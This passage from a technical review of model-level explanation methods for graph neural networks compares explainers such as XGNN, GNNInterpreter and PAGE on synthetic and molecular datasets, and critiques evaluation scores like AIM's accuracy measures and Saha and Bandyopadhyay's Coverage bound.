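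Besides the average number of neighbours, a network could use the presence of leaves, which are nodes with only one neighbour, as a shortcut to classify the whole dataset. Every tree has leaves, while every node in the cyclic families has at least two neighbours. Attaching a leaf to a wheel would test this, because the graph would still have many cycles. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wang and Shen, who reused the dataset, report such a test.

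Wang and Shen ran XGNN and GNNInterpreter on their own Is_Acyclic network. Despite extensive tuning, XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes, and its graph for "cyclic" had a class probability of 0.076. GNNInterpreter's graph for that class contained cycles, and its class probability averaged 0.999. The failure was clearly XGNN's, because it missed graphs that the network scored much higher. Wang and Shen were testing a competitor to their own method, but Azzolin and colleagues, who introduced GLGExplainer, also report that XGNN produced nothing meaningful on any of their three datasets.

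### Cyclicity, Motif and Shape

Wang and Shen also built their own datasets. Cyclicity and Motif start from the Rome graphs, 11,534 graphs with 10 to 100 nodes each. Cyclicity has coloured edges and Motif has coloured nodes. House-X is a house with both diagonals drawn in its square, and Complete-4 and Complete-5 are cliques of four and five nodes.

| Dataset | Classes with a pattern | Remaining class | Test accuracy |
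|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclicity | a cycle with only red edges, or only green edges | no cycle, or a cycle of mixed colours | 99.2% |
| Motif | House, House-X, Complete-4, Complete-5 | one of these motifs with an edge missing | 99.6% |
| Shape | lollipop, wheel, grid, star | random graphs | 97.3% |

The remaining class in Motif is well chosen because it contains motifs that lack one edge, so a network can't succeed by detecting most of a motif. Shape is less demanding because its graphs have no base, only the shape and up to 20% extra random edges. A network may therefore be able to use properties of the whole graph, such as its density.

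On Cyclicity, GNNInterpreter generated cycles of the right colour, but too many of them. The graph it generated for the remaining class contained no single-coloured cycle, but this success is weak evidence for the method because random graphs had an average probability of 0.962 for that class.

On Motif, the drawings for House and Complete-5 matched the planted motifs exactly. Those for House-X and Complete-4 didn't, although the network gave them a class probability of 1. Wang and Shen attributed the mismatches to the network, which they suspected of "cheating" with partly correct features. They similarly suggested that the wheels and grids on Shape were imperfect because the network detects triangles that share a node, or polygons that share edges, but they didn't test either suspicion.

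The lollipop drawings suggest that the explainer can be at fault too. Their average class probability was only 0.742, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Since the network recognises real lollipops well, with an F1 score of 0.969, GNNInterpreter probably often failed to find graphs that would have scored higher.

A further dataset, ColorConsistency, shows that a network can be highly accurate while following a rule different from the planted one. A graph is "consistent" if every edge has the colour obtained by mixing the colours of its two nodes. The graph GNNInterpreter generated for this class contained edges of the wrong colour, although the network's test accuracy was 99.6%. Wang and Shen suspect that the network fails to detect a few wrong edges. This is plausible given how they created inconsistent graphs, which was by recolouring some number of edges in graphs that have 69 edges on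 average. If every number was equally likely, only about 0.7% of all graphs had exactly one wrong edge. A network could misclassify half of those and still be 99.6% accurate.

### Counterexamples for House-X and Complete-4

Wang and Shen then tested their suspicion about the two mismatched motifs. They guessed, from what the Complete-4 drawing and the real motif had in common, that the network detects nodes that each have three neighbours of other colours. They found seven other motifs that fit this rule, attached each one to the same 5,000 base graphs, and counted how often the network classified the resulting graphs as Complete-4. They did the same for House-X with a longer rule and eight other motifs.

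| Attached motif | Graphs that the network assigned to the class |
|---|---|
| The real House-X | 99.8% |
| Eight other motifs that fit the suspected House-X rule | 55–88% |
| The real Complete-4 | 100% |
| Six other motifs that fit the suspected Complete-4 rule | 59–61% |
| A seventh motif that fits the suspected Complete-4 rule | 0.04% |

The network accepts motifs that the planted rule excludes, so GNNInterpreter's explanation correctly differs from that rule. But Wang and Shen also conclude that they read the Complete-4 drawing correctly, and the last row contradicts this. The seventh motif satisfies their rule, yet the network accepted it in only two of 5,000 graphs, so the network must also use something else. Counterexamples can prove that a network breaks the planted rule, but they don't establish which rule it follows instead.

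### PAGE and the planted motif

Shin and colleagues compared PAGE's drawings directly with planted motifs. Their BA-house and BA-grid datasets have 2,000 graphs each, with a base of five to ten nodes. One class has a complete house or grid attached and the other an incomplete one. Some graphs in BA-house have two houses. To score a drawing, they match it with the reference as well as possible and count nodes and edges:

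accuracy = shared parts / (shared parts + extra parts + missing parts)

This is the intersection over union used for instance-level explanations. The table also includes two molecular datasets, one labelled by whether a molecule contains a benzene ring and the other by solubility.

| Dataset | Network's test performance | PAGE | XGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-house | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| BA-grid | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
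| Benzene | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Solubility | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A drawing that contains the whole house can still score only 0.52, PAGE's score on BA-house. A house has 11 parts (five nodes and six edges), so a drawing with ten extra parts scores 11/21, or 0.52. Shin and colleagues report that PAGE returned complete houses, while XGNN's drawing included only three of the five nodes.

However, the experiment makes PAGE's task much easier. The node features encode whether a node belongs to the base, the head of the motif or its body, and PAGE only matches nodes with identical features. Shin and colleagues also assume that the number of reference patterns per class is known, which helps PAGE choose its clusters. Most importantly, every graph in the relevant class contains the motif, so PAGE's search for shared subgraphs might find the house even if the network didn't use it. Running PAGE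 on an untrained network would be a simple control. Shin and colleagues used an untrained network as a baseline for instance-level explainers, but they don't report PAGE's output on one.

### A class defined by a combination of motifs

The datasets so far mostly have one pattern per class. Azzolin and colleagues built BAMultiShapes to test rules that combine several patterns. It has 1,000 graphs with Barabási–Albert bases, and a graph must contain exactly two of the three motifs (house, grid and wheel) to be in class 1.

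A house can occur in either class, so a house alone explains neither. A drawing with a house and a grid would be a correct example of class 1, but it wouldn't show that a house and a wheel also make a graph class 1. Three drawings, one for each pair, would show all the valid pairs, but like any list of motifs, they couldn't show that the third motif must be absent. Comparing drawings with the planted motifs therefore tests whether an explainer finds the motifs in the rule, but not whether it finds how the rule combines them.

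### Taking the reference from common motifs

*Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2026) extends the comparison to data without a planted rule. Its explainer, DiGNNExplainer, handles heterogeneous graphs, whose nodes have different types, such as authors, papers and conferences. It generates graphs that resemble the training data and picks the one with the highest class probability.

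The paper measures "ground-truth faithfulness", the share of reference motifs that a class's explanation graph contains, averaged over the classes. For real data, the reference motifs come from Louvain community detection, an algorithm that finds densely connected groups of nodes. Each class has its own motifs where possible, but on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid all classes share one set, because a single motif, such as a house, can contain nodes of several classes.

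The network plays no part in choosing these motifs, so the score mainly measures resemblance to the data. The synthetic results illustrate the difference.

| Dataset | Classes | Reference motifs found | Average class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 4 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Tree-Cycles | 2 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Tree-Grid | 2 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

DiGNNExplainer found more of the reference motifs than XGNN, GNNInterpreter and D4Explainer on all three datasets, but its class probabilities are close to chance. Das and Heindorf explain that the network was heavily biased towards the class of base nodes. If so, the network hadn't learned the planted rule, and a graph full of the right motifs couldn't faithfully explain it.

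They defend the score as a safeguard against strange graphs with a high class probability. This is reasonable if the score is read as a measure of realism, but even then it doesn't penalize extra edges. With only one type of node, a clique of 15 nodes contains every motif of up to 15 nodes, so it would get a perfect score.

### The AIM framework

Proszewska and Siddharth's AIM framework compares a model's patterns with planted motifs and checks whether the model uses those patterns. Their case study covers models with built-in patterns, so no explainer has to search for them. One is ProtGNN, the prototype network from the B-XAIC tests. GKNN and KerGNN are graph kernel networks, which compare each node's neighbourhood with small learned graphs called filters. The prototypes or filters serve as the model-level explanation.

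AIM has ten scores, all between 0 and 1 and oriented so that higher is better.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A1, instance-level accuracy | overlap between an explanation and the reference |
| A2, model-level accuracy | similarity between the learned patterns and the reference motifs |
| I1, sufficiency | whether the prediction survives the random removal of about half the nodes outside the explanation |
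| I2, necessity | whether the prediction changes when the explanation is removed, along with about half of the other nodes |
| I3 and I4, robustness | overlap of explanations before and after small changes to node features (I3) or edges (I4) |
| I5, consistency | overlap of explanations from separate runs |
| M1 and M2, correctness | how much instance-level explanations change when someone alters the node features (M1) or edges (M2) of the learned patterns |
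| M3, redundancy | how independently the patterns respond to the graphs in the dataset |

Proszewska and Siddharth used the results to design a new graph kernel network, XGKN. It counts only walks that start at the node in question, normalises the node features, and combines the filter responses differently. The table shows the two accuracy scores.

| Model | BA-2Motifs: A1 | BA-2Motifs: A2 | BAMultiShapes: A1 | BAMultiShapes: A2 | MUTAG: A1 | MUTAG: A2 |
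|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| XGKN | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

XGKN improves on KerGNN everywhere, but GKNN has the highest A2 on both synthetic datasets. The A1 scores are somewhat inflated because Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off for each explanation to maximise A1. For comparison, an explanation that returned every node of a BA-2Motifs graph would score about 5/25, or 0.20.

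On the other instance-level measures, ProtGNN scored well on sufficiency and necessity, but its explanations were less robust than those of the graph kernel networks. All the models scored low on consistency.

### What would a random graph score?

A2 uses graph edit distance, the smallest number of node or edge additions and removals needed to turn one graph into another. Removing one edge turns a house into a five-node cycle, so their distance is 1. Turning a triangle into a house takes two new nodes and three new edges, so their distance is 5.

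For each reference motif, A2 takes the distance d to the nearest learned pattern:

A2 = 1 − average over reference motifs E of (smallest d(M, E) among the patterns M)

Proszewska and Siddharth normalise the distance but don't give the formula. One natural choice is to divide by the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs, which is the number of edits needed to delete one graph and build the other from nothing. The table shows the resulting distances on BA-2Motifs for imaginary models that learned only one pattern, with the house and the cycle as references.

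| Only pattern | Edits to the house | Edits to the cycle | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-node cycle | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Five-node path | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Six-node path | 4 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Five-node clique | 4 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Eight-node path | 8 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Triangle | 5 | 6 | 0.67 |

The actual models scored between 0.68 and 0.80. With this normalisation, a six-node path would score higher than all of them, although it contains no ring and can't be used to distinguish a house from a cycle. Dividing by the size of the larger graph instead would give the path 0.68, level with KerGNN. The five-node cycle scores 0.98 although it includes no pattern for the house, because the house and the cycle differ by only one edit.

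Random graphs of the right size would often score well too. Of the five connected graphs with five nodes and five edges, four are one edit away from a house. Having many patterns also helps, since only the nearest one counts. Proszewska and Siddharth tried 4, 8 and 16 filters for XGKN, and adding random filters to such a set could raise A2 but never lower it. They report no random baseline, so the A2 scores don't show that the models learned the planted motifs.

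M2 adds or removes each possible edge of a pattern with probability 0.5, which amounts to replacing the pattern's edges with those of a random graph. Yet the instance-level explanations hardly changed, either under M2 or when M1 altered the node features. Proszewska and Siddharth suggest that the models may not use their learned patterns as effectively as intended.

The explanations could also have stayed the same because the instance-level explainer is insensitive to the patterns. Measuring the model's accuracy after the replacement would help distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy stayed high, the exact patterns would matter little to the predictions and their resemblance to a house would be irrelevant, whereas a collapse would show that the model relied on the patterns and the explainer failed to reflect this.

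The patterns were also highly redundant, with different patterns responding to the graphs in much the same way. As printed, the M3 formula understates this redundancy because it counts each pair's correlation once but divides by twice the number of pairs, so even identical patterns would score only 0.5.

### Is the explainer wrong, or the model?

When a drawing differs from the planted rule, the explainer may have failed or the network may follow another rule. For explainers that maximise the class score, a quick check is to attach the planted motif to some base graphs and run the network on them. If these graphs score much higher than the drawing, the explainer's search failed. If the drawing scores as high or higher, the network responds to something other than the planted motif, and counterexamples like Wang and Shen's can help identify it.

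A planted shortcut tests the explainer more directly. Someone could train one network on graphs where houses always come with wheel-shaped bases, and another on graphs where motifs and bases are paired at random. Swapping the bases would show which feature each network uses. This check is needed because the earlier GOOD-Motif results show that a network can learn the motif even when the base predicts the label almost perfectly. If the first network uses the wheel and the second uses the house, a faithful explainer should draw a wheel for the first and a house for the second. If it draws a house for both, it is describing the data rather than the first network. The experiments by Wang and Shen, Shin and colleagues, and Proszewska and Siddharth don't include such a pair of networks.

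If a network's weights are set by hand, we know exactly what rule it follows, though such a network may be too small and simple to show how well an explainer works on a trained one. None of the experiments in this section does this, but the three-node network from the first section illustrates what such a test could reveal. With its original offset of −2.5, the network classifies both a triangle and a ring of four nodes as "triangle". With an offset of −3.5, a node only counts if it has at least three neighbours, so the network rejects both graphs. It still accepts a four-node clique, which has the highest class score of any four-node graph under either setting. An explainer that looked for the highest-scoring graph with four nodes would therefore return the clique for both networks, even though only the first accepts triangles.

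## Measuring how much of a class the explanation accounts for

Real datasets have no planted class rule to compare an explanation with. But if an explanation set captures the patterns the network uses to identify a class, most graphs that the network assigns to that class should resemble at least one motif in the set. Saha and Bandyopadhyay turn this idea into three scores, Coverage, Greedy Gain Area and Overlap, and offer mathematical guarantees for them. All three use distances between embeddings, so they measure resemblance as the network represents it.

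An older measure, also called coverage, compares the graphs themselves. In *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2022) look for a few graphs that show how to reverse the network's prediction for many inputs, such as harmless molecules that closely resemble mutagens. Their coverage is the share of inputs within a fixed edit distance of at least one of these graphs. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, so their program adds one graph at a time, each time picking the one that covers the most new inputs. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still reports coverage for such explanations, such as 93.72% on the molecular dataset BZR_MD.

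Edit distance counts every edit equally, although one edit may affect the network strongly and another not at all. Embeddings should reflect this difference. The term "coverage" can also mislead, because *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of a class that its logical rules still predict correctly without any chemically invalid patterns. The three kinds of coverage aren't comparable.

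### Sufficiency risk

Saha and Bandyopadhyay start from the membership function mentioned earlier, which gives each graph a code for the motifs that the network uses on it. If the motifs capture the network's reasoning, the code should be enough to predict the class score. Sufficiency risk is the mean squared error of the best such prediction:

SR(M, E) = average of (f(G) − average score of the graphs with the same code as G)²

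Here M is the function that assigns the codes, E is the explanation set and f(G) is the class probability. The outer average covers only graphs that the network assigns to the class. Suppose the class probability is 0.9 for two graphs with the code "star" and 0.7 for two with the code "lollipop". The risk is then zero. If all four had the same code, the best prediction would be 0.8 and the risk would be 0.01.

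The true codes cannot be observed, so Saha and Bandyopadhyay use a proxy. They assign each graph to the motif with the nearest embedding, provided it lies within a radius r. Graphs with no motif within r share the code "none".

### The three scores on ten graphs

Let D(G) be the distance from a graph's embedding to the nearest motif. Then

Coverage = share of the class's graphs with D(G) ≤ r

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, r is 0.5, and an explainer returns motifs X, Y and Z with embeddings 0, 0.4 and 1.1. The network assigns ten graphs to the class.

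| Graph | Embedding | Class score | Motifs within 0.5 | Nearest motif | Distance to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.90 | X, Y | X | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | X, Y | X | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | X, Y | Y | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.80 | Y, Z | Y | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | Y, Z | Z | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.95 | Z | Z | 0.0 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.95 | Z | Z | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.80 | none | Z | 0.8 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.80 | none | Z | 0.9 |
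| 10 | 2.2 | 0.95 | none | Z | 1.1 |

Seven of the ten graphs have a motif within the radius, so Coverage is 0.7.

Greedy Gain Area (GGA) measures how quickly the motifs reach that total. It ranks them by always taking the one that adds the most new graphs, then averages the running Coverage over all K motifs:

GGA = (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K) / K

where αⱼ is the Coverage of the first j motifs. Y comes first with five graphs, Z adds two and X adds none. GGA is therefore (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.63.

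Overlap measures redundancy:

Overlap = (sum of the motifs' separate counts − number of graphs covered) / number of graphs covered

X, Y and Z cover three, five and four graphs, so Overlap is (12 − 7)/7 = 0.71. Overlap ranges from 0, when no two motifs share a graph, to K − 1, when every covered graph lies near every motif. The redundancy score of Proszewska and Siddharth ignores the sign of a correlation, so it counts two patterns that respond in exactly opposite ways as redundant. Such patterns have an Overlap of 0 if they share no graph.

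GGA can't exceed Coverage, and a value close to Coverage isn't always good. When Coverage is high, a GGA close to it means that a few motifs suffice, while a lower GGA means that many contribute. When Coverage is low, a GGA close to it suggests that the explainer keeps returning versions of one motif. GGA also depends on the number of motifs, so only sets of equal size are comparable. For example, if two motifs each cover half of a class, GGA is 0.75, but a set with five copies of each scores 0.95.

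### The bound and the radius

The guarantee requires that moving an embedding by a distance d changes the class score by at most L × d. The number L is the Lipschitz constant of the head, the part of the network that turns embeddings into scores. Saha and Bandyopadhyay prove that the risk under the proxy codes is at most

L² × (average of D², counting uncovered graphs as zero) + ¼ × (1 − Coverage)

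The first term applies to covered graphs, whose scores differ from their motif's score by at most L × D. The second applies to uncovered graphs. The motifs don't constrain these graphs' scores, but numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼.

In the example, L = 1 is large enough for all the scores. The squared distances of the seven covered graphs add up to 0.24, so the bound is 0.024 + 0.075 = 0.099. The actual risk under the proxy codes is 0.0035.

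A covered graph adds L²D² to the bound's total, and an uncovered one adds ¼. Covering a graph therefore lowers the bound when LD is below ½, so the best radius is 1/(2L). This radius is best for any distribution of distances, so it doesn't need tuning.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay calculate L from the spectral norm of the head's weights, which is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector. The class probability also passes through softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax at least halves distances. If the calculation left out softmax, L is at least twice as large as necessary. The bound would still hold, but the radius would be too small, which would make Coverage lower than it could be.

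Coverage comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. With n independently drawn graphs, the sample value lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence this is about 1.36/√n, or ±0.136 for 100 graphs. For GGA, 2K replaces the 2 inside the logarithm, which gives about 1.73/√n for ten motifs.

### Random graphs that score well on 4Shapes

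Saha and Bandyopadhyay first tested the scores on explanation sets they had built themselves. In their 4Shapes dataset, each graph is a Barabási–Albert graph with one or more stars, lollipops, grids or trees attached, and the shape determines the class. The network reached 93% test accuracy. For each class, a "good" set contained five examples of the class's shape without the Barabási–Albert base, and a "bad" set contained five random Barabási–Albert graphs.

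The good set had higher Coverage in every class and a higher class score in three of the four. In the remaining class, the lollipop class in the paper's data-generation procedure, the random graphs had a higher class score but much lower Coverage. As mentioned earlier, the network recognises this class by the absence of the other three shapes. Saha and Bandyopadhyay confirmed this rule with Erdős–Rényi graphs, which the network also assigned to this class with high confidence.

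The random graphs got low Coverage, which correctly showed that they are atypical of the class. The lollipop set got high Coverage because lollipops are common in the class. But if the network's rule is the absence of stars, grids and trees, it isn't detecting lollipops either. The random graphs revealed that rule despite their low Coverage, and the evidence for it came from running the network on new random graphs.

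### Missing motifs on MixedShapes

MixedShapes has one class of graphs with stars or lollipops and another with grids or trees. For each class, Saha and Bandyopadhyay compared a set of motifs with only one of the two shapes to a set with both. The sets with both shapes had much higher Coverage, although the average class scores were similar. The one-shape sets had high Overlap, and their Coverage stopped growing after the first few motifs.

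This is the strongest result for the method, because Coverage revealed an omission that class score did not. The result depends on the network placing stars and lollipops in different parts of the embedding space. If the network represented both in the same way, stars alone could cover the whole class. That might correctly describe the network, but a reader who saw only stars would not expect the class to include lollipops.

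### XGNN, GNNInterpreter and PAGE on MUTAG

Saha and Bandyopadhyay then used XGNN, GNNInterpreter and PAGE to produce ten motifs per class for networks trained on real data. The table shows the results on the 188 nitro compounds of MUTAG.

| Class | Explainer | Class score | Coverage | GGA | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | GNNInterpreter | 0.987 | 0.411 ± 0.117 | 0.344 ± 0.150 | 6.573 |
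| Mutagenic | XGNN | 0.966 | 0.773 ± 0.117 | 0.710 ± 0.150 | 7.314 |
| Mutagenic | PAGE | 0.992 | 0.778 ± 0.117 | 0.721 ± 0.150 | 5.611 |
| Non-mutagenic | GNNInterpreter | 1.000 | 0.599 ± 0.185 | 0.514 ± 0.235 | 4.674 |
| Non-mutagenic | XGNN | 1.000 | 0.885 ± 0.185 | 0.829 ± 0.235 | 8.400 |
| Non-mutagenic | PAGE | 0.926 | 0.823 ± 0.185 | 0.639 ± 0.235 | 7.682 |

For mutagens, GNNInterpreter has a higher class score than XGNN but far lower Coverage. Its Coverage interval runs from 0.29 to 0.53, while those of XGNN and PAGE start at about 0.66, so the data support a real difference. XGNN and PAGE are only 0.005 apart, which is too close to rank them. For non-mutagens, all three intervals overlap and are too wide to establish whether GNNInterpreter is also worse there.

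Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute GNNInterpreter's low Coverage to disconnected and chemically invalid graphs, which XGNN's valency rule and PAGE's use of real molecules help to avoid. This is plausible, and running XGNN without the valency rule would test it directly.

The intervals describe how Coverage might change with another sample of molecules, but not with another run of the explainer, which could return ten different motifs. The result applies to this set of GNNInterpreter drawings, and only repeated runs could show how typical it is.

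The widths also imply the sample sizes. A margin of 0.117 corresponds to about 134 graphs and 0.185 to about 54, which add up to all 188 molecules. The sample therefore includes the molecules from which PAGE took its patterns. The formula assumes that the graphs are independent of the motifs, so PAGE's Coverage of new molecules may be lower than its interval suggests.

A paired test would compare the explainers better and needs no new data, since all three are evaluated on the same molecules. It would count the molecules that XGNN covers and PAGE doesn't, and vice versa. Such a test can often detect differences that separate intervals miss.

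### HIV inhibitors and film networks

OGB-MOLHIV contains 41,127 molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV replication. Only about 4% do, so the network's accuracy of 97% is barely better than always predicting "no". XGNN can't handle this dataset's node features.

| Class | Explainer | Class score | Coverage | GGA | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitor | GNNInterpreter | 0.449 | 0.812 ± 0.117 | 0.773 ± 0.141 | 7.781 |
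| Inhibitor | PAGE | 0.578 | 0.737 ± 0.117 | 0.713 ± 0.141 | 8.944 |
| Non-inhibitor | GNNInterpreter | 0.929 | 0.431 ± 0.013 | 0.362 ± 0.016 | 7.944 |
| Non-inhibitor | PAGE | 0.937 | 0.311 ± 0.013 | 0.215 ± 0.016 | 3.872 |

A set of motifs can have high Coverage even if the model does not assign all of them to the class, because a graph's class score can differ from its motif's by as much as ½ at the edge of the radius. For inhibitors, GNNInterpreter's motifs cover 81% of the class, but their average class score is below 0.5, so at least some of them would not be classified as inhibitors.

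Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute the low class scores to the network memorising particular molecules instead of learning a general pattern. They deleted random atoms from 50 molecules that the network had classified as inhibitors. Deleting one atom changed the prediction for 67% of the molecules, and deleting three changed it for 94%. But a molecule with a missing atom is also out of distribution, and a network trained on so few inhibitors may classify anything unfamiliar as a non-inhibitor. Applying the network to inhibitors that were not in its training data would be a better test of memorisation.

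Saha and Bandyopadhyay argue that more explanations would not help for non-inhibitors, because GGA is close to Coverage. Their own results contradict this for PAGE. Adding GNNInterpreter's motifs to PAGE's set would raise its Coverage from 0.311 to at least 0.431, because those motifs cover more of the class.

IMDB-Multi consists of networks of actors who appeared in films together, divided into three genres. Both explainers reached a Coverage of at least 0.91 in every class. Overlap, which can be at most 9 with ten motifs, was exactly 9.000 in five of the six cases and 8.599 in the other. In those five cases, every covered graph lay within the radius of all ten motifs, so any one motif would have achieved the same Coverage.

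Saha and Bandyopadhyay take this to mean that a few motifs are enough to explain each class. The radius may also be so wide that almost any graph would count as covered. One could test this by measuring what share of the graphs from the other two genres the same motifs cover. If the share is similar, the high Coverage is not specific to the class. None of the intervals on IMDB-Multi supports a difference between the two explainers. The margin of ±0.018 for one class must be a misprint, since even all 1,500 graphs together would give ±0.035.

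On REDDIT-Binary, a set of 2,000 discussion threads, XGNN produced only single nodes and lines, and its Coverage was zero. GNNInterpreter had higher Coverage than PAGE for both classes, but their intervals overlap for one class and not for the other, where GNNInterpreter scored 0.772 and PAGE scored 0.575.

### How much does the bound guarantee?

The guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. The following objections aren't in the paper, but they follow from its formulas.

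Saha and Bandyopadhyay also give a simpler bound that replaces each covered graph's distance with the radius:

L²r² × Coverage + ¼ × (1 − Coverage)

At the recommended radius of 1/(2L), L²r² is ¼, so the bound is ¼ × Coverage + ¼ × (1 − Coverage), which equals ¼ for any Coverage. Since no risk can exceed ¼, Coverage alone guarantees nothing at this radius. Any useful guarantee has to come from the distances inside the radius. Saha and Bandyopadhyay report Coverage for each explainer, but not the value of the full bound.

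Even the full bound is often uninformative with two classes. A network assigns a graph to the class with the higher probability, so every score in the average is at least 0.5. Scores between 0.5 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.0625, so the risk can't exceed that. For GNNInterpreter on mutagens, the uncovered graphs alone contribute ¼ × 0.589 = 0.147 to the bound, more than twice the maximum risk. For PAGE they contribute 0.056, so the bound is informative only if the covered graphs add less than 0.007.

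The risk is uninformative when the network is confident. If all scores in a class lie between 0.95 and 1, their variance is at most 0.025² = 0.000625, and the risk can't exceed that for any explanation set, even one that consists of a single isolated node. Low Coverage therefore doesn't show that the risk is high, although Saha and Bandyopadhyay interpret it as a sign of insufficiency.

They justify the definition by analogy with a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some quantity. The average score for each code is the best prediction under squared error, which also allows the link to distances. These are good reasons to measure how well a code predicts the score, but they don't justify leaving out the other classes. Suppose half of a dataset scores 0.97 for the class and the other half scores 0.03. If the average included all graphs, an isolated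 node that covered nothing would have a risk of 0.47² = 0.22, while a motif that covered exactly the graphs in the class would have a risk of zero.

The risk under the proxy codes is also easy to calculate without a bound, because Saha and Bandyopadhyay's proxy has only K + 1 possible values. With ten motifs, one needs eleven average scores, with some allowance for small groups. Their objection that estimating the risk would require an unstable regression in many dimensions may hold for codes in general, but it doesn't apply to this proxy.

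### From the proxy codes to the true ones

A bound on the proxy risk matters only if it also limits the risk under the true codes. Saha and Bandyopadhyay prove that the true risk is never higher than the proxy risk, assuming that the proxy adds no information about the score once the true code is known. They defend this assumption on the grounds that the proxy comes only from embeddings and uses nothing unavailable to the true code.

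But the network calculates the score from the same embedding, and the true code only lists motifs, so anything else in the embedding can affect both the proxy and the score. Suppose the network uses a house in every graph of a class, but the base also matters, so half of the graphs score 0.6 and half score 0.9. The true code is "house" for all of them, so the true risk is 0.15² = 0.0225. If the explanation set happens to contain one motif near each half, the proxy codes separate the two groups perfectly and the proxy risk is zero, even though the house doesn't explain the difference in scores.

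The same example contradicts a rule for deciding when to stop generating motifs. According to Saha and Bandyopadhyay, once Coverage stops growing, the remaining motifs can't reduce the proxy risk by much. But if the first motif lies within the radius of every graph, Coverage is already 1, and adding the second motif still lowers the proxy risk from 0.0225 to zero. The proof compares the upper bounds on the two risks, not the risks themselves. MixedShapes illustrates a more practical problem, since Coverage also stops growing for an explainer that generates only stars.

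Another guarantee contains an algebraic error. It is meant to give the minimum Coverage of the first t motifs:

αₜ ≥ K × GGA − (K − t) × Coverage

For the first two motifs in the ten-graph example, this gives 1.9 − 0.7 = 1.2, or 120% of the class. Dividing the right-hand side by t corrects the bound, because the first t terms of the sum are at most αₜ each and the others are at most the full Coverage. The corrected minimum is 0.6, just below the actual value of 0.7. For PAGE on mutagens, the corrected bound guarantees that the best five motifs cover at least 66% of the sampled graphs.

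### Angles instead of distances

In practice, Saha and Bandyopadhyay measure the angle between embeddings. They worry that rescaling the embeddings or the head could push ordinary Coverage to 0 or 1 without changing any decision. They therefore scale every embedding to length 1 and use a radius of

2 × arcsin(min(1, 1/(4L)))

However, the network still calculates its scores from the original embeddings, while the proof for angles only limits how much the head's output changes between the rescaled embeddings. The 4Shapes network sums its node representations, so two copies of a graph side by side have an embedding twice as long as that of one copy, in the same direction. The angle between the two embeddings is zero, but the class probability could rise from 0.73 to 0.88.

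Unlike ordinary Coverage, angular Coverage also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Ordinary Coverage at radius 1/(2L) also stays the same, because the distances and the radius both grow tenfold. But if L was 2, L falls to 0.2 and the angular radius grows from about 14° to 180°, so any motif covers every graph. Angular Coverage can still be used to compare explainers on one fixed network, as in the MUTAG experiment, but comparing it across networks is risky.

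### Close to a class, but not necessarily used

High Coverage means that the network represents much of the class in a similar way to the motifs, which a high class score can't show. Coverage also helps to identify strange drawings and missing types of graph. Saha and Bandyopadhyay found that good motif sets on 4Shapes had higher Coverage than random ones at every radius they tried. Sets with higher Coverage were also closer to the class in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two collections of points are. The second result is less surprising, because both measures depend on distances between embeddings.

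But being close to a class's graphs doesn't prove that an explanation shows what the model uses. Ten real graphs from the class could have high Coverage just because they are typical, without showing which of their parts matter. The experiments don't include a random sample of real graphs, which would be a useful baseline for any explainer. Coverage also isn't an independent test of a method that optimises something similar. *GnnXemplar*, for example, picks representative nodes so that as many other nodes as possible have one of them among their nearest neighbours in the embedding space.

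Saha and Bandyopadhyay also drew 1,000 sets of ten random points from the embedding space of the MixedShapes network to check that the three scores measure different things. They found that sets with the same Coverage often differed in GGA, and they report that many combinations of high Coverage, high GGA and low Overlap are possible. The points were arbitrary vectors that needn't correspond to any graph, and they were chosen without regard to how the network makes its decisions.

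Conversely, a faithful motif can have low Coverage. Suppose an embedding has two entries, the first for houses and the second for the size of the base, and the head uses only the first. A house on its own has the embedding (3, 0), and typical graphs in the class have (3, 4). The network gives them all the same score for the same reason, but the house is 4 units and 53° away from the others. With L = 1, the radius is 0.5 units or about 29°, so Coverage is zero by either measure. Adding a typical base to the house would raise Coverage to 1, although the base has no effect on the prediction.

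## Testing whether a model-level explanation predicts what the model does

A house with zero Coverage may still support an accurate rule, such as "graphs that contain a house belong to this class". One can test the rule by applying it to graphs that the explainer wasn't given and counting how often it predicts the same class as the network. The same test works for a surrogate model, a simple readable model fitted to reproduce the network's outputs. This agreement is the kind of "fidelity" that is measured without deleting anything.

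### Agreement on 100 unseen graphs

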